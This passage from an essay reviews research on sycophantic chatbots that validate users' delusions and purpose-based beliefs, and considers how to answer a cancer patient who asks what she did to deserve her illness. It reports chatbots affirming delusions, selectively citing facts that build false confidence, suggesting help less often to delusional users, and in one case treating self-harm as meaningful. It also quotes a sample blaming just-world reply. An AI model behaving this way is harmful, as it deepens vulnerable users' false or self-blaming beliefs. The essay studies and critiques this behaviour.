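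Reports of harm give a much darker picture because of how researchers obtain them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group that also supplied some of Moore and colleagues' chat logs. People described their own experience in 95 reports and someone else's in 90. Clinicians coded the chatbot as validating the person's beliefs in 59 cases and challenging them in three. Of the 102 reports that clearly described delusions, 18 involved religious themes and 17 mystical or "technospiritual" ones.

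The figures of 59 and three don't show that chatbots validate beliefs about 20 times as often as they challenge them, because people contacted the group when they believed a chatbot had done harm. If a chatbot had talked a user out of a delusion, that user would have had no reason to write. Most reports didn't clearly describe either response, and the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about it. The researchers also didn't check the reports against chat logs.

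### Whether the model leads or follows

When a chatbot agrees with a user that her accident was part of a plan, it may itself tend to explain events by their purpose, or it may only be sycophantic.

Several of Sharma and colleagues' results support sycophancy as an explanation. In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, the model most often agreed with what the user already believed and rarely invented claims outright. Most of these users asked for confirmation and built on it when they got it. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Training models on such ratings may make this agreement more common.

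But some evidence suggests that chatbots influence their users as well as echo them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of the same 19 people and labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. It then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, by an amount that fades over time. The model fitted the data much better when the chatbot's messages could influence the user's than when only the user's messages could influence the chatbot's.

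The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first than the chatbot's influence on the user (5.68 against 1.25 in log-odds), but it halved faster, in about 0.5 turns rather than 0.8. The effect of the chatbot's own earlier messages on what it wrote next took 2.5 turns to halve, whereas it would have faded as soon as the user changed the subject if the chatbot had only been echoing the user.

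This persistence could still occur without a leaning towards explanations based on purpose. A chatbot reads its earlier replies as part of the conversation and tends to continue in the same vein, so one sycophantic reply could lead to more. The analysis also relies on the order of messages, which can't rule out other causes, such as a topic that made delusional messages more likely from both the user and the chatbot.

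Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to show how far agreement alone can mislead someone. Their simulated user updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and each conversation has 100 rounds:

1. She states one of the two claims as her opinion, choosing each with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
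2. The bot looks at two new facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. An impartial bot reports one of the facts at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent something.
4. She updates her confidence.

If she assumes that the bot is impartial, each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. She becomes more than 99% confident in the false claim once the reports for it outnumber the reports against it by 12, because 1.5¹² ≈ 130. As she becomes more confident in the false claim, she states it more often and gets more support for it. When the bot was sycophantic in every round, half of the simulated users reached 99% confidence in the false claim. Very few did with an impartial bot, but significantly more did when the bot was sycophantic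 in even 10% of rounds.

Forbidding the bot to invent facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Only 40% of facts support the false claim, but at least one of any two does 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a truthful bot can usually find a fact that supports what the user believes. Similarly, a chatbot could list every coincidence around the date of an accident and leave out that week's ordinary events.

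Warning users that the bot might be sycophantic also helped, but only partly. Warned users soon noticed when a bot flattered them nearly all the time, and they stopped trusting it. Moderate sycophancy was harder to detect and still misled some of them.

The bot in these simulations isn't biased towards any claim, so it could make a user nearly certain that her accident was a sign even without a tendency to explain events by their purpose. The simulations show that this can happen but don't measure how often it does. Real users reason less perfectly than the simulated user but, unlike the simulated user, can also ask a friend.

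### Changing what the user believes

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared how chatbots respond to users with and without a delusional belief. The researchers based 30 invented personas on real cases and had a language model play each one in conversations with six chatbots. Each persona grew more distressed and eventually spoke of self-harm or harming others. In one version, the persona also had a delusion, such as believing they had received a messianic revelation, while in the matched version they had only the distress.

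Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 affirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. In the matched conversations, the figure was below 6% for every model, partly because those personas had no delusion to affirm. The differences between models are more informative because they show that a chatbot can support a distressed user without accepting what the user believes.

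The models recognised distress about equally often in the versions with and without a delusion, but they suggested seeking help up to 4.5 times less often in the versions with one. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B responded to self-harm with a safety warning in the version without a delusion, but treated the self-harm as meaningful in the delusional version.

These results show how models respond to a belief the user expresses, but not what they would say about purpose if the user expressed none. To measure both, an experimenter could ask a model why an accident happened in three versions, where the user says it was meant to happen, gives no opinion, or rejects the idea. Suppose the model affirms a purpose in 60% of its answers to the first version, 20% to the second and 5% to the third. The 20% would be evidence of the model's own leaning, and the difference between 60% and 5% would measure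 its sycophancy.

### Answers that leave religion out

The benchmark closest to the neutral version comes from the Consortium for the Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI, whose members come from four religiously affiliated American universities. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 150 everyday questions about subjects such as grief, forgiveness and what happens after death. The questions did not mention religion, and the models mentioned it in only about 8% of their answers, even though a brief reference to prayer or a priest counted.

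A model with a strong tendency to see divine purpose in events would probably have mentioned religion more often. The low rate also fits Guan's finding that models gave spiritual explanations almost no weight when nobody in the story endorsed them. But mentioning religion is different from seeing purpose. A model can suggest talking to a priest without giving a death any purpose, or tell a user that she lost her job so that she would become stronger, without mentioning religion.

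Wingate and colleagues argue that models leave out religion more than people expect. In their survey, 1,125 Americans rated whether they would expect answers to 343 questions to mention religion, and the average rating was close to "maybe". They built the benchmark from the 150 questions with the largest gap between people's expectations and the models' answers, so it exaggerates the typical gap. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, who may expect different things from each other than from a chatbot.

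Some of the supposed omissions of religion are debatable. In one, a model gave the age of the universe as 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation stories. Another example, a reply to a user who regretted a year of mistakes, is listed as having no religious content, although it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". The results for grief are also unclear, because one passage lists it among the topics with more religious references and another lists it among those with the fewest.

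### When meaning comforts and when it blames

Wingate and colleagues recommend that models offer religious support as one option and ask whether the user wants it. The case for this is strongest when the user has already said what she believes. A widow who trusts that God had a reason for taking her husband is not asking to be corrected, and no experiment could show that she is wrong. A chatbot may help her more by suggesting a prayer from her tradition or a visit from her minister than by offering only general coping techniques, and it can do so without claiming to know God's reason.

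Meaning can also help people who don't share a faith. One of Lin and colleagues' interviewees, who was miserable at work, felt less drained by office politics after the chatbot suggested treating the job as an "observation game". The suggestion gave them a use for the situation without implying that anyone had arranged it.

Comforting people by giving their suffering a meaning is hardest to defend when the meaning implies that they were at fault. The belief that an illness came to teach a patient humility implies that she was proud, and the belief that faith heals implies that people who stay ill don't have enough of it. Such beliefs suggest that patients deserve their illness, so a patient who first found one comforting may blame herself when her condition worsens. The user's religion may not support this inference. In the Book of Job, Job's friends insist that he must have sinned to suffer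 so much, and God rebukes them. A model that agrees with a believer that her illness is a punishment may therefore misrepresent her faith as well as hurt her.

Clinicians have a similar problem with patients who have delusions. Aquilina and colleagues describe the recommended approach as non-collusive empathy, which means acknowledging how real the experience is to the person without agreeing with the false belief, and guiding them towards coping and help. A chatbot can likewise acknowledge a user's fear that God is punishing her without agreeing that God is doing so. Ordinary religious belief is not a delusion, however, and Moore and colleagues excluded common religions and astrology from their code for delusional thinking.

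Telling a model to pay attention to the user's distress may not be enough. In Aquilina and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to assess distress before replying did not make models less likely to confirm delusions. Models confirmed delusions less often when they first assessed whether the user held a delusional belief and then wrote guidance for their reply. Even then, they suggested help to users with delusions less often than to users without them.

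### "What did I do to deserve this?"

Suppose a woman has just learned that she has leukaemia and asks a chatbot what she did to deserve it. A just-world answer might sound kind: "Illness often asks us to look at what we have been carrying. Is there someone you need to forgive?" With this answer, the chatbot accepts that she must have done something and encourages her to look for it, though it doesn't say outright that she deserves to be ill. If the chatbot added that an old quarrel with her sister had brought on the leukaemia, its explanation would be an example of immanent justice.

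A purely causal answer might be that leukaemia begins when a blood-forming cell acquires certain mutations, that the risk factors include radiation, benzene, smoking and some cancer treatments, and that doctors usually can't identify a cause in a particular patient. All of this is true, and the last part might relieve her. But she asked whether she deserved the disease, so the risk factors can sound like accusations, and the answer leaves out that she did not deserve it.

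A good answer could be: "You did nothing to deserve this. Nobody deserves leukaemia, and doctors usually can't find a cause. Is there something in particular you're worried about?" This answers the moral question before the factual one and lets her explain what she meant. If she is thinking of a job where she handled solvents, she needs facts about exposure and should mention it to her doctor. If she is thinking of an affair, the chatbot can tell her that it had no effect on her blood cells. If she believes that God is punishing her, the chatbot can say that many people of her faith reject this idea, suggest that she talk to the hospital chaplain, and encourage her to continue treatment.

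The right answer is also the one she hopes to hear, so it could still be sycophantic. One way to check is to have another user ask about a brother-in-law who has leukaemia and treated the family badly, with the user saying he had it coming. If the first answer wasn't sycophantic, the model's answer to this user should also be that nobody deserves leukaemia.

If she had lung cancer after smoking for 30 years, the chatbot could no longer say that doctors usually can't find a cause, because smoking probably played a large part. It could still say that she doesn't deserve cancer, just as the driver who ignored the warning sign didn't deserve a broken leg. Telling her that smoking had nothing to do with it would spare her feelings, but it would be false and could remove a reason to quit, and quitting can still improve her chances.
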